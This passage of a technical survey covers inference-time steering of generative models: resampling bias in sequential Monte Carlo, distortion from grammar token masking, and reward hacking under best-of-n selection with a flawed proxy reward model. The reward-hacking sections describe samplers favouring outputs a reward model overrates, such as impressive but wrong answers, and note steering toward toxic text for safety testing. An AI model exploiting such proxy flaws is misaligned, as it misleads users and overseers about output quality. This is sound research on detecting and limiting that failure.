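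Resampling makes particles share ancestors even when their weights are equal. If eight particles have equal weight and the sampler draws eight replacements at random, any two replacements have a 1/8 chance of sharing a parent. After 20 such rounds, any two particles have a 93% chance of sharing an ancestor.

This random copying can also bias the output. In the two-hump example with λR = 1, suppose that each of eight particles commits to a side at the start, but the previews only distinguish the sides at the last step. Resampling 20 times with equal weights before that step usually leaves all eight particles on the same side, so the final weighting can't change which side is drawn. A particle drawn at the end is positive between 51% and 52% of the time, compared with 71% without the 20 rounds of resampling.

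Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stein Guidance without Gradients*, prove that such a bias can grow with the number of resampling steps, n. Their base process is a simple random walk, and the reward is mild and smooth. The approximate value function is constant for at least the first seven eighths of the steps and only then begins to reflect the reward, but the sampler resamples at every step. They measure the error by total variation distance, the largest difference between an event's probability under the output distribution and its probability under the target. With N particles, this error is proportional to n/N whenever n is between 2 and N, so doubling the number of steps requires doubling the number of particles to keep the same accuracy. This is a problem because a guided proposal needs small steps, and therefore many of them, to be accurate.

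The theorem concerns samplers that resample at every step by independent draws. Subedi and colleagues resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold. In the long stretch where Zhu and colleagues' value function is constant, all weights are equal, so such a sampler would not resample and would avoid this source of bias. Singhal and colleagues resampled at only five of 100 steps with their image models. The counterexample therefore counts more against resampling by default than against waiting until the weights are uneven.

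### When the previews mislead

Every practical version replaces h with an approximation. Even with a poor approximation, the samples converge to the correct distribution as the number of particles grows, but getting close can require enormously many.

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, measure the quality of an approximation by its *Bellman error*, which compares the estimate at each state with the average of the estimates one step later. The two are equal for the true h. For language models that reason in T steps, they prove that the computation required can grow exponentially with T unless the Bellman error is small. If the error is at most of order 1/T, the computation SMC requires grows only polynomially. This is plausible because errors compound. Over 100 steps, a factor of 1.01 per step compounds to 2.7, while a factor of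 1.1 compounds to nearly 14,000.

Jain and colleagues found that, on a simple two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, the clean-sample estimate was fairly accurate near the end of sampling but close to random at high noise. Resampling based on these high-noise estimates discards particles more or less at random.

Better estimates make steering more effective. Singhal and colleagues steered a *text diffusion model*, which refines a whole passage at once, towards toxic language, a rare behavior that safety testers want to find. A separate classifier, not used for steering, labeled 1.2% of ordinary samples toxic, compared with 8.1% for best-of-8, 29.7% for SMC with eight particles, and 38.0% when a network trained on noisy text supplied the previews. When they generated images of specified ImageNet classes with four guided particles, the average probability that a classifier gave to the right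 class rose from 0.59 with clean-sample previews, which the Twisted Diffusion Sampler uses, to 0.88 with a classifier trained on noisy images. As with classifier guidance, this requires training a separate network for each new reward.

### The population and the sample that users receive

The convergence theorem shows that averages over the population of particles approach averages under the tilted distribution, and that the distribution of one particle drawn at random from the final population approaches the tilted distribution. The theorem doesn't cover the particle with the highest reward, which is the one users usually take when they want a single picture or answer.

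Choosing the highest-reward sample can move the output far from the tilted distribution, even when SMC samples that distribution perfectly. In the two-hump example with λR = 1, suppose SMC delivered eight independent samples from the tilted distribution. Each would be positive 73% of the time, but the best of the eight would be positive 99.997% of the time.

Singhal and colleagues report their main image results for the highest-reward particle. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, the GenEval score was 0.510 for one ordinary sample, 0.617 for the best of four, and 0.629 for the best of four SMC particles. Choosing the best of four ordinary samples accounts for about 90% of the gain. They used λ = 10 with a reward between −2 and 2, so a difference of 0.5 in reward multiplies a picture's odds by about 150. Sampling from this target is close to searching for the highest-reward picture, so the scores are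 weak evidence of whether SMC reproduces the target distribution.

Their results on text support the same conclusion. For one text diffusion model steered towards fluency, the best of four SMC particles matched the best of eight independent samples almost exactly in both fluency and the variety of words and phrases. Resampling halved the number of candidates needed and left the trade-off between reward and variety roughly unchanged.

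The effect of shared ancestry depends on whether the user needs one particle from a run or the whole set. If all eight of a robot's particles descend from one early ancestor, they may all pass the glass on the left. If the robot executes a randomly drawn particle each time, it could still go left in about 75 of 100 runs, as it should. But a weather forecaster who treats eight such particles from one run as an ensemble would see far too little spread.

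### Proposed repairs and their gains

*Tempering* introduces the reward gradually by multiplying r by a factor that rises from 0 to 1 during sampling, so unreliable early previews have little influence. Diffusion Alignment as Sampling (DAS, 2025) combines this with guided proposals. Oh and colleagues argue that it can still fail if almost none of the starting noises lead to a high reward. They choose the starting noise by *parallel tempering*. Several chains explore possible noises under weakened versions of the reward, and the chain with the full reward periodically swaps states with its neighbors. This is most useful for models that need few steps, because their first previews are informative. Oh and colleagues report consistent improvements on prompts that specify the layout or the number of objects.

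Another option is to learn a better approximation of h, known as a *twisting function*, and use it to move the particles. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) alternates between sampling and training, and limits how far each update can move the sampler. With the optimal twisting function, every particle has the same weight and the random error disappears. On text and image tasks, the method beat other steering methods at equal sampling budgets, with some trade-off between quality and diversity.

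*Nested SMC* needs no training. It tries several next states for each particle, picks one in proportion to its potential, and uses the average potential as the particle's weight. Yadala Chanchu, Abdulsamad and Naesseth (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo*, steered a text diffusion model towards toxicity with four particles and eight candidates for each, which meant evaluating 32 candidates at every step. The toxic share was 39% to 40%, compared with 25% for plain SMC. They also found that an earlier published "nested SMC" had left out the division by the old state's value. Without that division, the potentials no longer multiplied to exp(λ r), so the method converged to the wrong distribution even with infinitely many particles.

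Jain and colleagues' *Diffusion Tree Sampling* reuses past runs by storing every denoising path in a tree and passing the reward of each finished sample back to the noisy states that led to it. Its estimates at high noise therefore improve with each run, and its samples become exact as the number of runs goes to infinity. On two small image datasets, it matched the FID of the best competing method with as little as a tenth of the computation. A variant that searches for the highest reward matched best-of-n with as little as a fifth of the computation, but it no longer aims to sample from the tilted distribution.

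Zhu and colleagues avoid resampling. At each step, their sampler adds the same noise with opposite signs to get two candidates, then chooses between them in proportion to their estimated values. On average, this reproduces the gradient push without computing a gradient. They show this using Stein's identity, which relates noise to slopes. The sampler generates complete paths and records a weight for each. It then goes through them in order, and each new path replaces the current one with probability min(1, R′/R), where R is the current path's weight and R′ is the new path's. The paths are independent, so they share no ancestors, and the number needed for a given accuracy doesn't grow with the number of steps.

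They compared this sampler with others on a diffusion policy for a simulated hopping robot. The exact tilted distributions put 30%, 60% or 80% of their probability on actions that the critic ranks in the policy's top tenth. For each sampler, the table gives the largest gap between its cumulative distribution of critic values and the target's, averaged over eight situations. A gap of zero would be a perfect match.

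| Sampler | 30% target | 60% target | 80% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient guidance (TFG) | 0.179 | 0.281 | 0.359 |
| Feynman-Kac steering, 32 particles | 0.050 | 0.109 | 0.182 |
| DAS, 32 particles | 0.031 | 0.077 | 0.136 |
| Stein guidance, uncorrected | 0.217 | 0.280 | 0.404 |
| Stein guidance, 32 paths | 0.031 | 0.070 | 0.113 |

This test measures fidelity directly, although it compares only the critic's values, not the actions. The weighted samplers came two to six times closer to the target than gradient guidance. Without its correction, Stein guidance was about as far off as gradient guidance, so the weights account for most of its accuracy. Stein guidance has only a small lead over DAS, and it evaluated 64 candidates per step for each output, twice as many as a whole run with 32 particles. Every method did worse as steering became stronger.

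Zhu and colleagues' image test is less informative. Over 40 prompts, Stein guidance with two candidates per step had an average preference score of 0.83, compared with 0.35 for Feynman-Kac steering. But Stein guidance generated 11 complete paths per picture, while Feynman-Kac steering used four particles. With four candidates per step, Stein guidance's score fell to 0.34.

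## What does blocking forbidden tokens do to a language model's distribution?

Token masking removes illegal next tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Unlike SMC resampling, which uses weights to correct its candidates, it makes no such correction. It is still the industry standard for producing JSON, database queries and function calls. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) lists OpenAI's structured outputs and the open-source tools vLLM, Outlines and Guidance among the systems that include it.

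The constraint is usually a *grammar*, a finite list of rules that generates every legal text. The checking program is a parser that tracks where the text stands in the grammar. It allows a token if any legal text can follow, even if the model is very unlikely to produce one. Masking therefore in effect treats every nonzero h, the probability that the model will complete a legal text from that token, as 1.

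### Five bits, seventeen legal strings

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, illustrate the problem with five-bit strings. Their grammar accepts 00000 and every string that starts with 1, which makes 17 legal strings. A model that picks each bit at random gives each of the 32 strings a probability of 1/32, so the conditional distribution gives each legal string 1/17, or about 6%.

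Masking doesn't change the first bit's probabilities, because both 0 and 1 can begin a legal string. After a 0, however, every later 1 is illegal, so the remaining four bits must be 0. Masking produces 00000 half the time and each of the other 16 legal strings one time in 32. The probability of completing a legal string is 1/16 after a first 0 and 1 after a first 1. Weighting the first bit's probabilities by these values (the h-transform) would restore the correct probability of 1/17 for each legal string. The constraint itself requires a KL divergence of 0.63 nats from the base model, and masking adds another 0.75. The error grows with string length. With 20 bits, masking would still produce the all-zero string half the time, although it should appear on average once in 524,289 samples.

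A general formula follows from the rescaling. Let A be the total probability that the model gives to the legal tokens at one position. Masking divides the chosen token's probability by A, so a finished text s has the probability

q(s) = p(s) / W(s)

where W(s) is the product of the values of A along the text. For two legal texts s and s′, as Li, Li and Li (2025), in *AdapTrack*, show,

q(s) / q(s′) = [p(s) / p(s′)] × [W(s′) / W(s)]

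In the example, W is 1/16 for 00000 and 1 for the other strings, so masking makes 00000 sixteen times too likely compared with each of the others. Masking favors the texts for which the model put the most probability on illegal tokens along the way.

Alpay and Senturk prove that masking chooses the next token correctly only if h is the same for every legal token. They also prove that the error of a single step, measured by KL divergence, is at most the logarithm of the ratio of the largest h to the smallest. If a model would almost certainly follow the format whichever legal token came next, masking changes very little.

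The error can be large in ordinary code. In an example from *AdapTrack*, a programmer using version 2.0 of the PyTorch library wants the rank of a matrix. The model gives 57.4% to the function name "matrix_rank", which this version no longer has, 19.2% to its replacement, "linalg.matrix_rank", and 0.2% to "matrix_power", which does something else. Under the conditional distribution, the replacement would be about 96 times as likely as "matrix_power", but masking returns "matrix_power" 57.7% of the time and the replacement 20.1%. The model starts with "matrix" 60% of the time, which the mask allows because several valid names begin that way. The model then gives "rank" a probability of 99.6%, but the mask removes it, and most of the remaining probability goes to "power".

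### Estimating the completion probability

In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed *grammar-aligned decoding*, which aims to sample from the conditional distribution. Their algorithm, ASAp, begins like masking, estimating h as 1 for every legal beginning. As it samples, ASAp finds illegal tokens along each path and subtracts their probability from its estimates of h for the text before them. In the five-bit example, sampling 00000 once corrects the estimate of h after the first 0 to 1/16, so every later sample comes from the right distribution.

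A real grammar has far too many paths for ASAp to learn this way. Melcer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Approximately Aligned Decoding* that ASAp has to discover each error before it can avoid it, and that the number of possible errors grows exponentially with length. ASAp reaches the conditional distribution in the limit, but Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues note that it can take thousands of samples to start converging and that its estimates can be badly skewed in the meantime. After 100 SQLite test scripts, its samples were further from the conditional distribution than those from plain masking.

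AdapTrack uses the same estimates but applies them to the text it is generating. When it finds illegal tokens, it lowers its estimate of h for every earlier prefix and rechecks the tokens it has already chosen. It keeps each one with a probability equal to the token's new probability divided by its old one, and otherwise backtracks and picks another. In the PyTorch example, finding that "matrix_rank" is illegal lowers the probability of "matrix" from 60.46% to 0.55%, so AdapTrack keeps that token only 0.9% of the time. In the five-bit example, backtracking gives 00000 its correct probability of 1/17 from the first sample.

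The proof covers only strings that the sampler has explored, since h stays at 1 everywhere else. On 15 string-manipulation problems, AdapTrack's average KL divergence from the base model was 9.3, compared with 11.4 for masking and 12.1 for ASAp. On 15 bit-vector problems, the three were much closer, at 7.0, 7.1 and 7.8. All of these figures include an unknown amount of divergence that the constraint itself requires. When completing function names, AdapTrack called the language model 20% to 60% more often than masking did.

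Özgü and colleagues' method, SHIM, trains a predictor of h before generation. It draws 1,000 unconstrained texts from the model, labels each by whether it fits the grammar, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the parser's position in the grammar, the partly written word and the candidate token. During generation, SHIM multiplies each legal token's probability by the classifier's prediction and rescales. The classifier is the text counterpart of a twisting function, the learned approximation of h in SMC, but SHIM uses no particles. The output always obeys the grammar because SHIM only reweights tokens that the mask allows. But nothing corrects the classifier's errors, so drawing more samples doesn't bring the distribution closer to the target.

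On 14 bit-vector grammars, the average KL divergence was 0.16 for masking, 0.35 for ASAp after 100 samples, and 0.04 for SHIM with a logistic regression classifier. SHIM took 2.5 seconds per text, masking 3.0 and ASAp 16.6. SHIM was faster than masking, probably because it avoided dead ends that force long completions. SHIM came closer to the target than masking on three of four database queries and did worse on the fourth, the only one that joined tables.

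These KL figures probably understate masking's error. Özgü and colleagues compare the distributions only on legal texts that appeared among 1,000 samples from the unconstrained model. A text like "matrix_power", which the model almost never writes but masking often returns, would usually be missing from that set.

### Reweighting whole texts

Since masking distorts each text's probability by the known factor 1/W, a sampler can also leave the tokens alone and correct finished texts. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues do this with *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC), which repeatedly revises a sample at random. Their sampler starts from a masked text, keeps a random opening portion, and lets masked decoding write a new ending. It accepts the new text w′ in place of the old text w with probability

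min{1, [p(w′) q(w | w′)] / [p(w) q(w′ | w)]}

where q(w′ | w) is the chance of proposing w′ from w. The unknown p(C) cancels, so the sampler can compute everything it needs. If each proposal is a complete rewrite, the ratio simplifies to W(w′)/W(w). In the five-bit example, the sampler always accepts a move from 00000 to a string that starts with 1, but accepts the reverse move only one time in 16. The share of 00000 falls from 50% to 27% after one step, 16% after two and 6.9% after five.

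Every text in the chain is legal, and the distance from the conditional distribution never increases from one step to the next. On the string, bit-vector and sentence-parsing problems that Park and colleagues used for ASAp, ten steps cut the KL divergence to a fifth of masking's when each proposal was a complete rewrite, and to about half when it kept part of the old text. But ten steps require generating up to ten more texts for each sample. In a small timing test by Özgü and colleagues, MCMC took 2.4 to 20 times as long as SHIM per legal text.

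SMC corrects the text during generation. Lew and colleagues applied it to language models in 2023, with unfinished texts as the particles. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes a version in which a finished text has a potential of 0 or 1, and the next tokens come from a proposal that is easier to sample. If masking is the proposal, the sampler multiplies each particle's weight by A at every step. These weights are exact and take almost no extra computation because the sampler has already computed A, whereas SMC for images has to estimate its weights from blurry previews.

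The weights lag behind h. In the five-bit example, a particle that starts with 0 keeps its full weight at the first bit, then loses half of its remaining weight at each of the next four. If the sampler runs eight particles to the end without resampling and draws one in proportion to weight, it returns 00000 in 7.8% of runs, close to the correct 5.9%.

Rejection sampling also has adaptive versions, including one that works on single tokens. The sampler draws a token, checks only that one, and draws again from the rest if it is illegal. This samples exactly from the masked distribution, so it keeps the distortion from masking, but the parser no longer has to check the whole vocabulary. Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025), in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, generated 7.6 tokens per second this way, compared with 2.0 for the better of two methods that prepare complete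 masks. Lipkin and colleagues' weighted version also estimates A, so SMC can use it as a proposal.

Constrained adaptive rejection sampling (CARS) works on whole texts. It records each dead end and removes its probability from later attempts. Because this removes only illegal texts, the relative probabilities of legal texts stay the same, and the accepted samples follow the conditional distribution. In Özgü and colleagues' timing test, CARS still rejected 44% to 62% of its attempts.

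### Does a closer match give better answers?

*AdapTrack* includes the clearest positive evidence. Li, Li and Li used 419 functions from the TensorFlow library that have longer names in version 2 than in version 1. The checker had information about which version was installed, but the model didn't. The researchers also tested on function names in real code from GitHub and on two general programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. The table gives the percentage of Qwen2.5 Coder 7B's first answers that were correct.

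| Task | No constraint | Masking | AdapTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow names, version 2 | 7.2 | 18.4 | 54.9 |
| TensorFlow names, real code | 21.7 | 35.6 | 49.3 |
| HumanEval | 65.4 | 64.2 | 69.2 |
| MBPP | 66.9 | 66.7 | 70.8 |

AdapTrack's gain is largest when the model's most probable answer is forbidden and its next most probable answer begins differently, which is when masking gets stuck. This seldom happens in general programming, where the gains are a few points. With another model, StarCoder2 7B, AdapTrack beat masking on both benchmarks but didn't beat unconstrained generation on either. Li, Li and Li attribute such cases to the checker, which sometimes rejects correct programs.

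Loula and colleagues (2025) report in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* that SMC let small open models outperform models more than eight times their size in tests on data-science code, database queries, goal inference and molecule design. SMC can also enforce rules about meaning that a grammar can't express, so some of the gain may not come from undoing the distortion that masking causes.

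Newer results are less favorable. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains a model with the grammar in the loop and compares this approach with several sampling methods that use ten particles. On one task, Gloss, none of the sampling methods meaningfully improved on *greedy decoding*, which takes the most probable legal token at every step. Full SMC scored 0.236, well below the greedy score of 0.339. That SMC run also used a separate score for faithfulness to the source text, and flaws in that score may partly explain the result. But even an accurate sampler sometimes returns unlikely answers, and a user who wants one correct answer may do better with a likely one.

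In software testing also, a lower KL divergence didn't always mean better results. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues ran a testing program for an hour on 100 SQLite scripts from each sampler. It reached 28.3% of the code's branches with scripts from masking, 29.9% with scripts from ASAp, and 33.7% with scripts from the best MCMC variant. ASAp reached more code than masking even though its KL divergence was worse. Among the MCMC variants, those with worse KL divergence had higher coverage, though the differences were small. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the best variant produced many versions of the same script, which is useful for finding bugs even if the scripts don't appear in the right proportions.

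### Endless repetition

Masking guarantees a legal text only if the text ends. JSON permits any amount of blank space between its elements, so a model can keep adding spaces there and still be able to complete a legal text. If the model puts most of its probability on an illegal token, masking may shift that probability to the space. Once the context ends in a run of spaces, the model predicts another, and the text may never end.

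Li, Rahili and Zhao list reports of this from users of several JSON tools, including Outlines, Ollama and OpenAI's JSON mode. The Outlines developers responded by allowing only a single space, which stops this loop but not others. Penalizing repeated tokens, another common patch, also leaves the distortion in place.

Their own experiment shows how masking changes the way a model fails. They had Qwen2.5-32B-Coder write scripts for a video game, with a parser that checked grammar, variable names and types. Without the constraint, scripts failed because of bad syntax or names that didn't exist. With it, the only failures were outputs that reached the limit of 1,500 tokens, usually while repeating themselves. The constrained model still completed more sets of scripts than either unconstrained model, so the repetition was a smaller problem than the errors it replaced. However, unconstrained Claude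 3.5 Sonnet produced more sets that scored 90 or more out of 100, with 38 compared to the constrained model's 33.

### Does a required format harm reasoning?

In 2024, Tam and colleagues found that language models reasoned worse when they had to answer in JSON, XML or YAML, and that stricter formats did more harm. Many researchers suspected that the distortion from masking was the cause. Lee and colleagues tested this by separating the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They gave six open-weight models problems in mathematics, science and logic, and compared free-form answers with answers in four formats, with and without a mask.

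Asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, while masking accounted for 1.6 points. Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a significant effect, and in 36 of these the effect appeared even without the mask. Better sampling can't recover most of this loss, because a prompt that requests JSON changes the base distribution before any steering starts. Even exact samples from the conditional distribution would reflect the weaker reasoning.

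Three of the four closed models tested lost no points on average when asked for a format. But one of the three, GPT-5.4-nano, lost 59 points on mathematics when a mask enforced XML, compared with less than three when it was only asked for XML. The average effect of masking is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on a particular model and format.

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that the harm depends on how close a model is to its limits. On hard competition mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89% with or without JSON, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% and GPT-4o-mini from 62.3% to 34.3%. Haiku still scored 80.7% when the prompt asked for the same content in prose, so the length of the instructions explains only a small part of its drop. The models were prompted to use JSON, and no tokens were masked.

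Haiku 4.5 was also one of the models that Lee and colleagues found unharmed. Both results can be right, because Fan used harder problems and a much more elaborate format, with separate fields for the known values, the approach and a check of each step. Fan also found that much of Haiku's loss came from answers that ran out of tokens, but GPT-4o-mini's loss remained when Fan quadrupled the token limit.

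Other evidence suggests that the effect is often small or absent. Fan reports that Yuan and colleagues (2026) used causal inference and found no effect of format in 43 of 48 cases. Fan also found that no format significantly changed any model's accuracy on easy problems. Claude Opus 4.7, a frontier model, scored 96.2% on a demanding mathematics competition without JSON and 91.0% with it, a difference of seven problems out of 133.

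The results on both sides of the dispute fit the explanation that a format lowers accuracy when it takes away room to reason. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to answer through a function call, the model usually wrote no reasoning, and its accuracy fell to 10%. When models reasoned freely first and then converted the answer to JSON, Haiku recovered 80% of its lost accuracy and GPT-4o-mini 87%. Lee and colleagues also found that reasoning first recovers most of the lost accuracy, whether the model formats its answer in a second pass or thinks before it writes.

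Letting a model think first helps less if the format applies to the prose itself. Asking Qwen3-32B to write in LaTeX, a markup language, lowered the judged quality of its writing by 6.8 points without thinking beforehand and by 8.4 points with it. Writing freely and converting the text to LaTeX afterwards reduced the loss to half a point.

### Diffusion language models

Most diffusion language models start from a row of blanks. At each step, the network predicts a probability distribution over tokens for every blank position. The sampler draws a token for each position independently, keeps some of them and blanks out the rest. Because the draws are independent, blocking forbidden tokens at each position can't enforce a rule about which tokens may appear together. Dang and Ermon (2026) give the example of a two-character number in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient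 Inference over Finite Automata*. Both "1." and ".1" are legal, so a point must be allowed in either position, but independent draws can then produce "..".

Their method handles rules that a *finite automaton* can check. This is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a text one token at a time, changes state at each token, and accepts the text if it ends in an approved state. Let H(i, s) be the probability that the tokens from position i onwards, drawn independently, take the automaton from state s to an approved state. With pᵢ(v) for the predicted probability of token v at position i,

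H(i, s) = Σ pᵢ(v) × H(i + 1, state after reading v in s)

where the sum runs over all tokens v. After the last position, H is 1 in an approved state and 0 elsewhere, so the sampler can fill in the whole table from right to left. H is the exact completion probability for this step's prediction. Drawing the tokens from left to right with the h-transform then gives exact samples from the prediction restricted to legal texts. For the five random bits, it gives 00000 a probability of 1/17.

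The calculation is exact if each token takes the automaton to only one next state. Such an automaton would be too large for database queries, so Dang and Ermon use one in which several paths can produce the same text. As a result, texts with more paths become too likely.

Even an exact step doesn't make the whole generation exact, because the independent prediction leaves out how later predictions depend on the tokens already kept. Suppose the model writes two tokens, one per step, and the first is A or B with equal probability. The second token is B 10% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B, and the rule requires it to be B. At the first step, the network predicts a 50% chance of B in the second position, regardless of the first token. Restricting this prediction to legal texts leaves the first token at 50:50, so the sampler writes AB half the time. The model's distribution conditioned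 on the rule gives AB only 10%. Dang and Ermon acknowledge that sampling the whole generation exactly is intractable.

Their experiments measure accuracy and speed, not closeness to the conditional distribution. On function calls in JSON, the constraint raised the accuracy of the model Dream-7B from 63.9% to 71.5% when it chose the most probable tokens, and from 22.3% to 69.0% when it sampled at random. Without the constraint, only 31% of the random samples were legal. A version of the algorithm that fills in the table in parallel added 4% to the running time in a test on 200 function calls. On database queries with the most probable tokens, accuracy rose only from 52.7% to 53.0%, although 28% of the unconstrained queries were illegal.

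## What happens when the constraint is a learned score that can be wrong?

A parser can check exactly whether a text fits a grammar. Nobody can write such a checker for "helpful" or "beautiful", so developers train a network, called a *reward model*, to predict which outputs people prefer, and steer by its score. That score is a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for the *true reward*, which is the quality users want. Reward models learn from a limited number of judgments, so they overrate some outputs and underrate others.

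Gradient guidance can overshoot even when the reward is correct, and a perfect sampler can't correct a wrong reward. Tilting weights each output by exp(λ × reward), so overrating an output by δ multiplies its odds by exp(λδ).

Suppose an assistant gives an ordinary answer 90% of the time, a good one 9% of the time, and an impressive but wrong one 1% of the time. The true rewards are 0, 1 and −1, but the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. With λ = 1, exact samples from the tilted distribution have an average true reward of 0.14, up from 0.08 without steering, because good answers become more common. With λ = 3, 60% of the answers are impressive but wrong, and the average true reward falls to −0.33.

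### The winner's curse

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) studies this failure in methods that draw several complete answers and use the proxy reward to choose one. It compares best-of-n to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the winner is often whoever most overestimated the prize. The highest-scoring of n answers likewise tends to be one that the reward model overrates.

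Overrating alone doesn't make the chosen answers worse. Suppose the proxy reward is the sum of the true reward and an independent error, each with a standard normal distribution. The answer with the highest proxy reward out of 16 then has an average proxy reward of 2.50, half of which is error. Its true reward is still 1.25 higher on average than that of a single answer, and it keeps rising with more answers to choose from.

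Khalaf and colleagues reserve the term *inference-time reward hacking* for a worse outcome. Stronger steering keeps raising the average proxy reward and the KL divergence from the base distribution, but beyond some point it lowers the average true reward. The *hacking threshold* is the steering strength at which the average true reward peaks. In best-of-n, the number of samples, n, sets that strength.

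To analyze this, they replace each proxy score with its percentile u among the base model's answers. A single answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, while the best of n has the density n uⁿ⁻¹. The average true reward of best-of-n is therefore

f(n) = ∫₀¹ r(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du

where r(u) is the average true reward of answers at percentile u. In their toy example, r(u) is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), so quality rises with the score up to the 92nd percentile and then drops steeply. If the highest possible true reward is 1, a single sample averages 0.19, the best of 12 or 13 averages 0.68, and the best of 80 only 0.32.

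### Is hacking inevitable?

Khalaf and colleagues call their main theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". It covers best-of-n and similar methods with any bounded true reward, and under it f either always moves in one direction or turns exactly once. That allows four patterns: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall (hacking), and a fall followed by a rise, which they call *reward grokking*. Because hacking is only one of the four, the theorem doesn't show that it must happen, despite its name.

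Best-of-n can produce reward hacking only if a little selection improves the true reward on average, but the average true reward decreases as the score rises among the highest-scoring answers. With independent normal errors, answers with higher scores are always better on average, so this hacking doesn't occur.

The theorem is also too broad as stated. Suppose an answer's true reward is 1 if its percentile lies between 0.40 and 0.60 or between 0.985 and 0.995, and 0 otherwise. With best-of-n sampling, the average true reward rises from 0.21 at n = 1 to 0.22 at n = 2, falls to 0.09 at n = 8, climbs to 0.39 at n = 109, and then falls again. The proof relies on a result about how often an integral can change sign, but that result applies only when the function inside the integral is fixed, and here it changes with n.

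For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if r(u) has a single peak. This is a reasonable assumption about a reward model that is roughly right except at the top of its range. A developer should still check it, because if r(u) has more than one peak, a search for the hacking threshold may stop at the wrong one.

### How far best-of-n can move from the base model

The density n uⁿ⁻¹ also gives the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base distribution. The divergence is the average of log(n uⁿ⁻¹) over the selected answers. Since log u averages −1/n among them, this comes to

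KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives a divergence of 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. If answers can tie or repeat, the true divergence is lower, so the formula is an upper bound.

A small KL divergence limits the damage from a flawed reward because outputs that the base model almost never produces must stay rare. Best-of-n has the stricter limit that no kind of answer can become more than n times as likely, since the reward model can only choose from the n draws. For example, if one answer in 1,000 contains dangerous advice and the reward model ranks such answers above all others, best-of-16 returns one 1.6% of the time and best-of-1,000 returns one 63% of the time. Even 1.6% may be too often if the advice is dangerous enough.

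Other methods can do more harm at the same KL divergence. If the base model produces an output once in a billion samples, a sampler that returned it 10% of the time and otherwise behaved like the base model would have a KL divergence of only 1.75 nats, less than best-of-16. A similar problem can arise in training. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), cited by Khalaf and colleagues, showed that a KL penalty may not prevent hacking if very large reward errors are too common.

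### Choosing how hard to steer

*Soft best-of-n* draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × proxy reward). Lowering λ makes the choice more random, so the sampler relies less on the highest scores. The drawback is that users have to set both n and λ.

Khalaf and colleagues propose *Best-of-Poisson*, which draws one answer plus a random number of extra answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The number of extra answers follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ, the method's only setting. The chance that every extra answer falls below percentile u is exp(−μ(1 − u)), which is exponential in u, like the weight in a tilted distribution. At the same average percentile, the tilted distribution has the lowest possible KL divergence, and Best-of-Poisson's is at most 0.007 nats higher.

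This near-match applies to tilting by percentile. Tilting by the raw score can favor the top answers much more strongly, for instance if a few scores lie far above the rest. Best-of-n is already close to optimal by this measure, exceeding the minimum by only 0.002 nats at n = 16. The practical advantage of Best-of-Poisson is that μ can take any positive value, so users can adjust the steering finely.

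Near-exact tilting doesn't prevent hacking, so users still have to find the right strength. *HedgeTune*, also by Khalaf and colleagues, does this once, before deployment:

1. Collect answers from the base model, and score each with both the proxy and the true reward.
2. Convert the proxy scores to percentiles and estimate r(u).
3. Find the setting at which a slight increase no longer changes the average true reward.

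For best-of-n, the last step means solving

∫₀¹ r(u) (1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

In the toy example, the solution is n = 12.5. HedgeTune requires true rewards but not the language model's probabilities. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting these rewards from a language model judge or from a reward model too expensive for everyday use. If the judge or reward model overrates the same answers as the proxy, HedgeTune will set the steering too strong.

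### Hacking in language models

Khalaf and colleagues first tested these ideas on a reward with a deliberate flaw. They had Pythia, a small language model, write 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and treated a reward model's scores as the true reward. The proxy agreed with these scores except among the best summaries, whose order they reversed. The true reward rose and then fell under both best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5% of summaries, soft best-of-n with the best λ gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50.

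Khalaf and colleagues' second experiment used reward models with natural errors. Following a design from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), they treated a reward model trained on human preferences as the true reward and used it to label comparisons for training weaker proxies. They trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 of these comparisons, and in half of the cases they gave 25% of the comparisons wrong labels. The proxies then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts.

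Hacking was more pronounced with wrong labels and with less training data, but it sometimes appeared even when all the labels were right. Some proxies instead lowered the true reward from the start, so it was best not to steer. With others, the true reward rose only at large n, after falling or staying flat. When hacking occurred, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ reached the peak true reward and stayed close to it as n grew.

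### Why gradients can find worse flaws

Best-of-n can exploit only the reward model's errors on samples the base model produces, but a gradient can lead the sampler to outputs the base model would almost never produce. The reward model wasn't trained on such outputs, so its scores for them are unreliable, and following the gradient favors outputs whose scores are too high. For example, Zhou and colleagues' critic gave overly high scores to robot actions far from the data.

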